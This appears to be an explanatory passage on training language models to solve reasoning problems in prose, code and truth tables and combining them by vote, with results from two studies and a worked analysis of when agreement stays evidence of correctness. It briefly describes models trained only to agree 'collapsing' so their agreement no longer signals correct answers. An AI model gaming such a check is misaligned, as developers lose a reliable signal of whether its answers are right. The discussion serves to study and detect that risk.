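A developer who has some known answers can train a model to use several methods without rewarding agreement between them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, taught models to solve logic problems in prose, in Python code and with truth tables. A truth table lists the possible combinations of true and false statements. The model crosses out those that contradict a premise and checks whether the conclusion holds in all the others. The code served only as another way of writing out the reasoning and was never run.

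For each of 1,000 training problems, the model wrote ten solutions in each form. The researchers kept the first one that reached the known answer and used the requested form. They trained the model on these solutions and repeated the process two or three times. Afterwards, the model solved each test problem once in each form, and the final answer was chosen by a vote among its answers.

Before training, Gemma 2 9B scored 69.5% on FOLIO with a single prose solution and 72.9% with a vote over three. After training, it scored 76.9% in prose and 78.9% with a vote over the three forms, the latter matching Logic-LM's score with GPT-4. The vote helped most on problems that needed five to eight steps and slightly lowered accuracy on easy ones.

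Adding truth tables made sense because they address mistakes that are common in prose solutions. About two thirds of the wrong prose solutions either overlooked a possibility or reversed a rule, for instance by treating "if A then B" as if it meant "if not A then not B". Zheng and colleagues looked at 13 problems that only the truth table had solved, and 12 involved an "or", a rule that had to be used backwards, or both.

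### Teaching a small model to write programs

One method can also supply training material for another. To help Llama 3.2 3B write better programs, Saparkhan and colleagues gave it 4,000 training problems from MATH with prose solutions and had it rewrite those solutions as programs. They kept only the programs whose output matched the known answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process, which produced 2,790 programs in all.

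The model then had two small sets of added weights, one for programs and one for prose, and switched between them as needed. The prose set was trained on the original prose solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One prose solution | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| One program | 19.2% | 32.4% |
| Vote over prose solutions | 46.6% | 51.4% |
| Vote over prose and programs | 48.4% | 52.8% |

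Programs improved a great deal, and no stronger model had to write examples for them. But training still depended on known answers, so the result isn't evidence that a model can teach itself a new method through agreement alone. The prose vote rose by 4.8 points and the combined vote by 4.4, so the advantage of adding programs shrank from 1.8 points to 1.4, although Saparkhan and colleagues describe it as having grown.

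### Whether agreement becomes less informative

Training two methods together may remove the differences that made their agreement good evidence that an answer is right. Whether this matters depends on why they come to agree more often. Suppose two methods are each right 60% of the time, fail independently, and give the same wrong answer in 10% of the cases where both fail. They then agree on 38% of problems, and an agreed answer is right 96% of the time.

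If training on known answers makes each method right 80% of the time, agreement can become more common while remaining nearly as reliable a sign that an answer is right. Even if the error correlation rises to 0.5 and the chance that two wrong answers match rises to 30%, the methods agree on 76% of problems and are right on 95% of those. Training that rewards only agreement could instead make the methods agree on every problem while they stay right on 60%. A developer who saw only the rate of agreement would think the second kind of training had worked better.

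The clearest test of training with known answers comes from Zheng and colleagues, who compared one model trained in all three forms with three models, each trained in a single form. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B on FOLIO.

| Training | Average of the three forms | Vote over the three forms | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.0% | 2.7 points |
| Three separate models | 69.1% | 77.3% | 8.2 points |
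| One model for all three forms | 73.6% | 78.9% | 5.3 points |

Voting improved accuracy less when one model had learned all the forms. There were fewer errors left to correct, but voting also removed a smaller share of them, about 20% of the average error for the joint model compared with 27% for the separate models. Joint training slightly reduced the share of problems that only one form could solve, so the forms probably became more alike. They still improved enough that voting with the joint model was the most accurate, by about three questions out of 203.

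The small-model study supports the same conclusion. Before training, stopping at the first match between a prose solution and a program was one percentage point more accurate than a full vote over prose. After training, it was less accurate than the vote, and matches came sooner, so the model needed 8.4 solutions per problem instead of 10.4. The programs may have picked up the approach, and some of the mistakes, of the prose solutions they came from. The test had only 500 problems, so each percentage point represents five problems and the change could partly be luck.

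Both studies used known answers, which limit how far the methods can drift towards agreeing on errors. The collapsed models, trained without known answers, are the extreme case, in which the methods always agreed but their agreement was no evidence that an answer was correct. A developer could detect milder drift by measuring how strongly the methods' errors correlate on a few hundred marked problems before and after training. It may also help to keep one method out of training, since a model can't learn to match a check that doesn't affect its reward.
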